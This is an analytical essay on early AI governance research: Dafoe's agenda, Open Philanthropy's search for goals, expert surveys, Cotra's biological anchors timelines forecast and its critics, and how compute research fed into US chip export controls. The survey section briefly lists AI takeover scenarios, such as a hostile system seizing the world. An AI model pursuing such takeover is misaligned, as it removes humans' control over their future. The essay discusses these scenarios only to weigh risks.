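Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of FHI. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), presents a scenario set one year in the future. A leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber operations or science within 6 to 24 months, but it does not know which abilities will come first or how to develop them safely. Dafoe describes AI governance research as preparation for this situation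 and others with similar stakes. He was most concerned about lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems with the wrong goals, and competition so intense that people sacrifice everything else they value to keep up.

He divided the research into three clusters and compared them to the work of planning a new city.

| Cluster | In the city | A question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Will powerful abilities arrive one by one or all at once? |
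| AI politics | The conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses | What could start an international race, and how could countries get out of it? |
| Ideal governance | The master plan | What arrangements would assure powerful groups that an agreement served their interests? |

An earlier draft, which Flynn quoted in 2017, had a fourth cluster for crafting the actual policies, the work closest to a decision. The published version has no separate cluster for it.

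The agenda begins with the speed of progress, because if most abilities arrive together there is little point in studying their order. A bottleneck could cause this. Suppose progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and is only as high as the lowest of the three. If they stand at 1, 1 and 0, progress is 0, and raising the third to 1 makes progress jump to 1. Tracking the inputs might give some warning of the jump, but watching only what AI systems can do would give none. Whether progress can jump this way would matter to a government that planned to wait for clear signs of danger before acting.

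Most of the agenda's questions have no such obvious user, and Dafoe deliberately did not rank them. He told researchers to look for questions that were important, tractable, neglected and suited to their own skills. As a simpler rule, he suggested starting with the questions that "most grab you". He was willing to advise individuals on priorities, but he thought the community had a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise.

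This made sense for a new field that needed lawyers, economists and experts on China as well as computer scientists. MIRI's agenda, by contrast, committed a group to particular problems and gave reasons for leaving others out. Funders could not learn from Dafoe's agenda which work to fund first, or what result would show that a line of work was finished.

### What research is for

In 2020 Dafoe explained how he expected this research to be useful. He reasoned that someone, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, would eventually make important decisions, and that research done beforehand could supply assets to help that person decide well. An asset might be a technical solution, an insight, or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker already trusted.

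In Dafoe's product model, research is valuable because it answers a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model, since people can say in advance what they want from it. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from the effects on the people involved, who learn the subject, meet one another, earn a reputation and train junior colleagues. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product. For technical AI safety, he thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value, but still less than half.

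Dafoe took his main example from the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard think ahead. But when diplomats tried to negotiate control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details nobody could have planned for, including Soviet espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed technical experts who were already close to people in power. Dafoe concluded that any detailed plan for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that people who had practised making such plans would be better prepared.

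The example also gives some support to the product model, because Szilard learned from something Wells had published and did not need Wells to be present. Dafoe accepted that written products would become more important as particular problems became clearer, and he still advised most researchers to focus on writing good ones. A weak paper is unlikely to earn its author much credibility, so the 80% depends partly on the quality of the other 20%.

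### A funder without clear goals

By 2021, the lack of agreed goals was a practical problem for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Luke Muehlhauser led its grantmaking on AI governance, and since about 2015 the foundation had struggled to find enough grants that met its standard. Few people shared its longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight. It could have paid people who did not share this view to pursue useful intermediate goals, but it did not know which goals were useful, or even which would do more good than harm. It also could not easily hire them to find out, because it had trouble defining research projects that would help even if the researcher did not approach them from a longtermist perspective.

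Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They disagreed about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and about whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with existing methods. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field now had more experienced people. He noted that a funder can act without a consensus, but he took the disagreement as a sign that nobody had good answers.

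Several people, including him, had worked on the problem and made small gains. He did not tell everyone to work on it, and recommended that would-be strategists first study widely and get experience in government or at a leading AI company. Alternatively, they could take a narrow question from someone better placed to know why the answer mattered. The recent work he had found most informative included forecasts of AI progress and studies of the semiconductor supply chain, both more concrete than most of what Flynn had in mind.

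Much like Flynn, he advised other people to build skills and credibility for a "crunch time" when people would make the most important decisions about AI. If it came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and to last 2 to 15 years. Someone who took this advice in 2021 might have had only about four years to prepare.

### Surveys of scenarios and goals

Muehlhauser's evidence came from private conversations, but surveys gave similar results. In August 2020, researchers wrote to 135 people at leading organisations in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In one scenario, a single hostile system quickly took over the world. In two others, humans lost influence more gradually or to many systems at once.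 The remaining options were war, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

Individual answers varied widely, even though the median estimates were almost the same for all five named scenarios, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. For the hostile superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The survey team also reported that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. This is weaker evidence of disagreement, because six probabilities that add up to 100% average less than 17%, so most people will give at least one low estimate.

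Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). The disagreement mattered because the scenarios call for different work. Someone who expects a single system to take over should try to influence the first company to build it, while someone who expects war has more reason to work with defence ministries.

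Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and 107 replied. Those 107 outnumbered the people Clarke thought were working in the field for long-term reasons, so they probably included many from related fields. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and what other goals they would add. An intermediate goal had to be more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a single project. Rethink Priorities gave developing a better or cheaper malaria vaccine as a comparable goal in global health.

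Respondents also gave their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. The other questions were about the size of the risk and the likely date. A funder could compare all the answers to see whether people disagreed about a goal because they expected different dangers or had different plans for the same one.

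The announcement contained no results, and readers had to ask for access to a folder containing a summary. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because it had changed its mind about the risks and partly because so many people had asked for access that it reached the sharing limit. It kept its rules on passing the information on.

One critic thought a survey was the wrong method, and that finding good intermediate goals required someone to reason carefully backward from the desired outcome. A survey cannot replace that reasoning, since 107 people may share the same mistake. But it can give whoever does the reasoning a list of options to compare, and show a funder which assumptions are in dispute.

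### Fifteen perspectives

Matthijs Maas, another governance researcher, tried to map the disagreements. His series *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* drew on more than two years of focused conversations to set out 15 perspectives. Each was a cluster of views that tended to go together: assumptions about technology and politics, a rough story of how to succeed, historical analogies, and the goals and near-term actions that followed.

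Maas distinguished three things that people often wanted at once. A group has strategic clarity when it has a detailed account of the problem and a clear plan based on it. The field has consensus when nearly everyone accepts the same plan, and coherence when different groups' plans do not ruin one another. He suggested that the field might do without consensus, since several groups could each follow their own well-reasoned plan as long as the plans were compatible.

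That approach is useful, but compatibility is hard to achieve on the questions that divided Muehlhauser's contacts. If one group works to speed up AI in democratic countries and another works to slow it down everywhere, their efforts may largely cancel out, even if both are clear about their reasons. A reader suggested that Maas add, for each perspective, the evidence that should change its supporters' minds. With that addition, a funder could have moved money between perspectives in response to events. The reader also noted that the series seemed to have stopped after its second post. Maas's later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, still described the field as unclear about its own research programmes.

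### Signs of agreement in 2023

Some agreement did appear on concrete choices. In 2023 GovAI researchers sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a survey about 50 practices that companies developing AGI might adopt, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported overwhelming support for many of the practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. At about the same time, *A summary of current work in AI governance* noted that recent conversations suggested more consensus on intermediate goals too.

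The experts had not resolved the older disputes. People who fear war and people who fear a hostile superintelligence can both want a company to test its models before release, without taking a position on whether AI progress should be faster. It is also easier to agree that a practice is good than to decide how much to spend on it. Still, unlike the earlier surveys, the 2023 survey listed specific actions companies could take with systems they were already building.

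### How strategy research failed to reach a decision

Some questions were so broad that no answer could change a decision. Suppose a government asks how AI will affect international security and learns that AI could shift the balance of power. A minister could cite this to support either a national AI laboratory, to get ahead, or a treaty, to prevent a race. Dafoe's agenda also includes a narrower question, whether outsiders will be able to observe that an AI system is safe. If they cannot, an agreement that relies on unintrusive inspection will not work, and negotiators will need a different one.

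A useful project needs a question whose answer would affect a decision and a method that has some chance of finding that answer. The question does not always have to be narrow. Whether faster progress is more dangerous is a very broad question, and a convincing answer would change many grants, but nobody had a study that could provide one.

Other work may have been good, but few people could check it. A reader with experience of government planning told Muehlhauser that hardly anyone seemed to be doing the obvious things, such as listing possible goals or running tabletop exercises. Researchers at several institutes had told the reader that nobody was working out which policies were needed. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of private work over the years, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions.

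Publication might not have changed their minds, but it would have let critics identify the step they rejected so that others could study it. Newcomers could also have avoided repeating the work. Secrecy can be justified, for example when a report describes a new way to cause harm, but Muehlhauser thought such hazards explained only a minority of the cases in which his foundation had trouble handing strategic questions to outsiders.

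Some conclusions were also too cautious to use. Flynn thought the field could confidently give governments only three or four pieces of advice: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, set up joint international research projects. Hardly any government would say it opposed the first three. Commenting on the fourth, Brundage warned that a big new project might leak information and make the subject more political. He suggested that governments could instead give money and hardware to existing developers who agreed to inspections. He meant this only to illustrate how many options remained open, but an official could estimate its cost and ask developers whether they would accept it.

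Researchers can be useful while being open about their uncertainty. They can say which option looks best now, how confident they are, and what evidence would reverse their advice. An official who has to decide within days can act on that, whereas a call for further research mainly helps other researchers.

### The people and institutions it left behind

The usual defence of this period, based on Dafoe's field-building model, is that its researchers learned enough to be useful later, even if few of their papers changed a decision. Jade Leung is probably the best example. She commented on Flynn's account of disentanglement research, helped lead GovAI, and later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Flynn was GovAI's founding assistant director and, according to Brookings' profile *Carrick Flynn*, then became a research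 fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

Dafoe spoke to officials while the field was still small. His *Select Recorded Talks* includes a keynote at an event with senior Canadian officials and a European Commission workshop. He later moved to Google DeepMind, according to an interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His career supports the claim that governance research prepared people for influence, though in his case mainly inside a company.

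These examples are some evidence for Dafoe's argument, because he made it in 2020, before governments began hiring many people to work on advanced AI. But a few successful careers cannot confirm his figure of 80%. Able people who cared about AI might have reached similar positions by going straight into government, where they would have learned more about how officials make decisions. Dafoe also had an interest in the argument, because he ran a research group that needed funding and almost any project trains somebody. Funders could test the argument by tracking the people they supported and those they narrowly turned down, and by asking officials which advisers and ideas had made a difference.

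Oxford closed FHI, where much of this work began, in April 2024, after its Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. GovAI had left Oxford in 2021 and survived, and is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary. Its researchers could take their skills and contacts with them, as the field-building model would predict, but unwritten knowledge is harder to preserve. Dafoe admitted in 2020 that he could not easily write down much of what he had learned about international control, though he could draw on it when a particular situation arose. A government can use that kind of knowledge only if it knows which people to consult.

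## Biological anchors: a forecast made for a grantmaker

While Muehlhauser was having trouble defining strategic questions that outsiders could answer, his colleague Ajeya Cotra was trying to forecast when transformative AI might arrive, which Open Philanthropy needed to know for itself. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had asked her for a report, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Alexander, a blogger who follows AI forecasting, estimated that the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted a draft in September 2020. In Clarke's terms, this was targeted strategy research, and it had a known client, which is unusual in the field.

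### The decisions that depended on a date

The expected arrival date of transformative AI affects how much a foundation should spend on AI risk, how soon, and on what. If the technology is a century away, the money can probably do more good elsewhere for now. If it is close, slow field-building looks less promising, as Clarke noted.

The report also tested an assumption the foundation already held. In 2016 its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had written that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra therefore calculated the probability that it would arrive by 2036 and got about 15%.

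She defined transformative AI as software that, if people used it everywhere it was profitable, would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, as the industrial revolution did. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would raise it to 20–30%.

### Six guesses at the computation required

Cotra asked when some project would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, explains that she concentrated on computation because it is easier to measure than data or ideas, and because many methods that succeeded after 2012 were decades old and had needed faster machines.

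Nobody knew how much computation would be enough, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount is. There are very different ways to count the computation that went into producing a brain. These are the biological anchors, and she gave each one a weight. The requirements below are in arithmetic operations and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement | Weight |
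|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
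| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were much too low. For comparison, training PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime estimate roughly tenfold, partly because human-made machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

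Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. Each multiplies the operations a model performs per "subjective second", the number of data points it needs, and the length of each data point. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra assumed the model would need about as many operations per subjective second as the brain, and estimated the number of data points from experiments on how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size. The length of a data point, called the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

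For illustration, a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ data points of about nine hours (10⁴·⁵ seconds) each would take 10³⁴·⁵ operations to train, or about 3 × 10³⁴. If each data point required only one second, the total would be 10³⁰. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

### When someone could afford it

The other half of the model forecasts how much computation a developer could buy. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She based this limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result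 every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

Combining the two halves gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the early probabilities were probably too high, since a shortage of data or new regulation could cause delays even when the computation was affordable, and that the late ones were probably too low, because people would have found other routes by then.

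### Changing one number

A simplified version of the model, without the limits on spending, prices and algorithms, shows which inputs matter. It uses the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. At her rate of price decline, it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so a $1 billion run would perform 4 × 10²⁶. Algorithms would be four times as efficient by then, making the run equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms.

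From 2025, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, and computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow by a factor of 1.32. Together they multiply the run's effective computation by about 2.5 a year. The run is still too small by a factor of 19 million, and closing that gap at this rate takes 18.6 years.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective computation | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|
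| Cotra's central values | 2.5× | 2044 |
| Requirement raised to 10³⁷ | 2.5× | 2050 |
| Algorithms 1.7 times as efficient each year | 3.1× | 2039 |
| Algorithms 3 times as efficient each year | 5.6× | 2032 |

Making the task more than 300 times as hard delays the date by about six years, and restoring the spending limit would lengthen that delay. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.32 to 3 times a year, brings the date forward by more than a decade. That rate is a bold extrapolation, since algorithms would have to be nearly 800,000 times as efficient by 2032 as in 2020, and Cotra's own limits might not have allowed it. Still, the date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with biology.

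### What Open Philanthropy did with the forecast

There is little public evidence of how the forecast affected grants, and the sources discussed here don't identify any grant that it changed. When Cotra (2020) posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to circulate its main charts widely, because the numbers were still changing and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". A year later, Karnofsky (2021) was more confident, and in *Forecasting Transformative AI* he called the method the best available way to make a best guess about dates. Open Philanthropy put the report first under "AI timelines" in a list of its staff's writings on AI risk.

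Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives the most specific account. By then she expected transformative AI sooner, which in theory meant moving money to AI from other areas, such as biological risks. In practice, the change did not affect how much the foundation spent on AI. Even under her earlier forecast, the foundation had wanted to spend more on AI than it did, but it lacked the staff to find and assess grants. A better forecast therefore had almost no value for deciding how much to spend, at least within the range of dates she was considering. She expected the main change in her own work to be expressing urgency more openly when recruiting people.

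The predicted date may have mattered more to the choice of what to fund. Muehlhauser's 2021 essay, which linked to Cotra's draft, advised preparing for a later "crunch time". That advice makes much more sense if the median forecast is 2050 than if it is 2030.

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made the stronger accusation that a 30-year median and low estimates of the danger had been "in control of funding" (Yudkowsky 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*). He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that they would judge MIRI by the view that Cotra's report represented, and he invited people with inside knowledge to correct him.

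In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter said that most of the foundation's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. According to the commenter, many staff held such views, and many also thought that money could achieve more in those scenarios. The 2016 review of MIRI fits this account, since the foundation's advisers had asked how useful MIRI's agenda would be if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by people close to the foundation, who took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly in case it drew others into building AI.

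These are recollections, and nobody in the exchange sorted the grants by the arrival date each was based on. If the recollections are accurate, the published median may have influenced other people's plans more than the foundation's.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Four years earlier, Yudkowsky (2021) had attacked the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge. In his view, only available computing power appears on any graph, and the computing power evolution needed for the brain is almost no guide to how much engineers will need.

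His best argument compares computation to energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they consume energy.

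Yudkowsky also objected to treating progress in algorithms as a steady reduction in the computation a task needs. If algorithms merely halve that amount every two or three years, then a programmer limited to the techniques of 2006 should be able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation, which he found absurd. Since knowledge accumulates, he expected researchers to find a method that needs less computation, and thought Cotra's dates were predictably too late. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had compared computers with brains and predicted strong AI for around 2010. He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did.

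That December, Karnofsky replied that the report did not assume deep learning would be the method that succeeded. It described one expensive method that would probably work, and by the time anyone could afford it, someone might well have found a cheaper one. On this reading, the forecast is a soft upper limit on the date. It was meant to influence people who started by assuming that transformative AI was nowhere near, and Karnofsky agreed that it gave people who already expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

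He was less impressed by Platt's law. His own median was about 40 years away, while others who had studied the same report had medians of 15 years or less. He also thought Moravec's prediction looked rather good for one made decades in advance about a technology nobody knew how to build.

Karnofsky's reply answers the electricity argument fairly well, because an upper limit does not have to resemble the route people actually take. But a funder who treats 2050 as the latest likely date should expect AI well before then, and so should plan differently from one who treats it as the median. Cotra had considered this and decided to treat her figures as a rough central estimate, because she thought likely delays offset the chance of finding a route that needs less compute. Anyone who planned around 2050 as the median was relying on that judgement, which the report did not support with a calculation.

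Yudkowsky also made an important mistake in suspecting that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond its level, however large they became. The models kept improving as developers enlarged them.

### Cotra's revisions

By August 2022 Cotra had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The biggest reason for the change was that she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. She had pictured a model able to do nearly everything a remote scientific worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist on their own, automated researchers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to about one year.

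This also made the short horizon more plausible, because much AI research consists of writing code, which a model can learn from quick feedback. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. In the simplified model, correcting that alone brings the date about two and a half years closer. She acknowledged a bias against changing her mind too fast, since a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse.

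In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, put his own values into Cotra's model and got earlier dates than she had. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

### The forecast against the record

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with data and projections from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the report in 2022, discussed the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Effective computation grew 3.6 times a year in the two forecasts, compared with 10.7 times in Epoch's figures. The 3.6 figure seems to reflect faster growth in spending than Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation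 but much too low on algorithmic progress. They had efficiency growing by about 30% a year, while Epoch's data showed 200%. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030.

Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six systems and found that the best one of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 original to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. Cotra instead assumed a halving every two or three years, because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment delays the forecast date by about five years in the simplified model. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard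 tasks than on easy ones like the 2012 benchmark, so even the 16-month figure was too slow.

Alexander considers the report a qualified success. Progress came largely from computation, as Cotra expected, and the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. A reply posted three days later, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argued that this cancelling should worry people. It compared the report to an economist's growth forecast that comes out sensible only because the Second Coming at one extreme balances an alien landing at the other. A prime minister given that forecast would doubt the middle of the range as well. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review by David Roodman dated April 2020, had already criticised the draft, chiefly for how it combined its different approaches.

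The critic's analogy is a good reason to distrust the spread of the forecast. It is a weaker reason to distrust the central estimate, because the model gives almost the same date when it uses only the brain-based anchor for tasks of hours to days. The reply also correctly said that Cotra's model leaves out the gains newer systems make by reasoning for longer when they answer. These gains probably explain some of the recent speed-up, though one commenter pointed out that long reasoning soon becomes expensive. Finally, the reply claimed that the report probably made funders' policies worse, but gave no example of a decision the report had worsened.

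The alternatives to Cotra's 2020 forecast varied in quality. In 2017, eight members of the Future of Humanity Institute privately forecast when AGI would arrive, and the median of their median dates was 2034. One participant published the dates in 2025. In 2022, a group of professional-style forecasters predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's prediction of $1 billion for 2025 was far more realistic. A funder could have gotten a better date than hers by asking well-informed people to guess, but only if it knew which people to ask.

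As of December 2026, nobody knows the right date yet. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, which is close to the lower bar Cotra adopted in 2022. The original definition looks further off, since the world economy is growing nowhere near 20–30% a year. Growth is an imperfect test, because the definition assumes that people use AI wherever it is profitable, and most American businesses do not use it at all. Still, few people who follow the field would now give 2050 as their median.

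### Planning around a doubtful date

Open Philanthropy asked a sensible question for a grantmaker, and Cotra answered it with unusual openness about what she did not know, but her answer depended on an input she had barely researched. She gave readers tools for changing the inputs, but as Hobbhahn pointed out, the published model used single values for the rates of progress, so it understated the uncertainty. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Had it shown results for algorithmic efficiency growing by a factor of 1.3, 1.7 or 3 a year, the dates would have ranged from 2032 to 2044 without any change to the biological assumptions.

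People also repeat a median more widely than its caveats. Cotra replaced hers after two years, but people were still arguing five years after the draft about whose decisions it had governed. When the foundation first received the median, it could have set conditions under which it would stop using it. A new measurement of algorithmic progress would have been an obvious condition, because that part of the forecast rested on so little evidence.

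It could also have tested individual grants against an early date. A student who began a doctorate in 2021 and finished in 2027 would have only five years to gain influence before 2032, but more than twenty before 2050. A grant that made sense only with the longer career depended on the most slowly researched number in the report, whether or not anyone at the foundation realized it.

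## Computing power: research that reached export controls and AI laws

Computing power ("compute"), on which Cotra based her forecast, is also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Advanced AI chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few firms can make them. Since 2022, governments have based export controls and several AI laws on compute. Researchers had already studied this approach, but it is hard to prove how much their work contributed to the governments' decisions.

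### What makes chips easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is well suited to regulation. Large-scale training is easy to detect because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained model can share it. Compute comes in standard units that people can report and verify. A few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

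A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful systems, influence who can build them, and enforce rules. For example, Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register of AI chips and physical limits on how many chips can work together. They disagreed among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

The paper appeared in February 2024, after the most important American decisions, so it explains their logic but can't have caused them. Earlier research that could have influenced them was narrower and dealt mostly with factories.

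### The map of the supply chain

Most of this research came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that Carrick Flynn joined after his time in Oxford. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its money. Its staff studied semiconductors in detail, the kind of research that Muehlhauser found more informative than most strategy work.

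In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) found that China depended most on foreign suppliers for photolithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next most advanced type. Khan expected that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all refused to sell China their best equipment, Chinese factories would eventually manage 90-nanometre chips at best. Smaller transistors make chips faster and cheaper, and leading AI chips used 16 nanometres or less.

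In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted 94 chipmakers that, as of 2019, could make chips at 180 nanometres or below, or planned to. Sixteen could reach 22 nanometres, and only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel were at 5 nanometres or aiming for it. A leading factory cost over $10 billion, with chipmaking machines accounting for up to 80% of that. Khan and Flynn estimated that denying China these machines would cut its share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%.

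They still wanted Chinese companies to be able to buy foreign chips for peaceful commercial purposes, because this would give the companies less reason to develop their own. The democracies could still refuse sales to the military or to surveillance agencies. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) turned this approach into a decision tree, with controls to try first and others to fall back on. It advised against acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods.

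Officials could use this work much more easily than most of the early governance research because it showed which machines mattered, who sold them and which governments would have to agree.

### From the map to the controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced controls on exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. The rule also restricted the help that Americans could give to some Chinese chip factories. Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their high-end AI chips in China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

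By then, people from CSET had worked in the White House. Matheny held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, and the news site Semafor later called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip restrictions. Saif Khan, who wrote or co-wrote the three supply-chain studies described above, also joined the National Security Council, according to his profile at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. He later became the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI policy.

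These moves show that people who knew the research were close to the decision, but not what officials would have done without it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the United States had been tightening its chip controls since 2018, in response to Chinese industrial policies that went back to 2014. Khan noted in a 2019 brief that advanced lithography machines also already needed export licences, which governments often granted. By 2020 the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to ship its best machine to China.

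A closer comparison of the advice with the policy is more informative.

| | CSET's advice | The 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny it | Restricted it |
| Advanced chips | Sell them for peaceful commercial use | Cut off high-end AI chips for the whole country |
| Allies | Act together where possible | The United States acted first and kept negotiating |

The controls matched the research on equipment but not on chips. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* gives a reason for the difference. Earlier rules had barred sales only to military users, much as CSET recommended, but Chinese resellers had reliably got the chips to the military. According to an account on JD Supra, a legal news site, Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said that national security required the rule at that time, even though talks with two allies, the Netherlands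 and Japan, were unfinished.

The research probably helped officials decide which machines to control. The much broader decision to stop sales of the best chips to China was due more to the failure of narrower rules than to the research.

Funders and political opponents often have a reason to exaggerate this kind of influence, funders to show results and opponents to show that outsiders captured the government. The Washington Examiner stresses that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the controls, but it concedes that such ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's views. Buchanan told the newspaper that in government he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

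### How 10²⁶ became a legal threshold

The evidence of influence is stronger for one number, 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. In June 2023 Matheny, by then head of the policy research organisation RAND, proposed to a committee of the House of Representatives that companies should have to report large training runs, and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of "large" (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). That September his colleague Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that the same number could be the threshold for security rules, and described it as several times the computation used to train any AI system yet made (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

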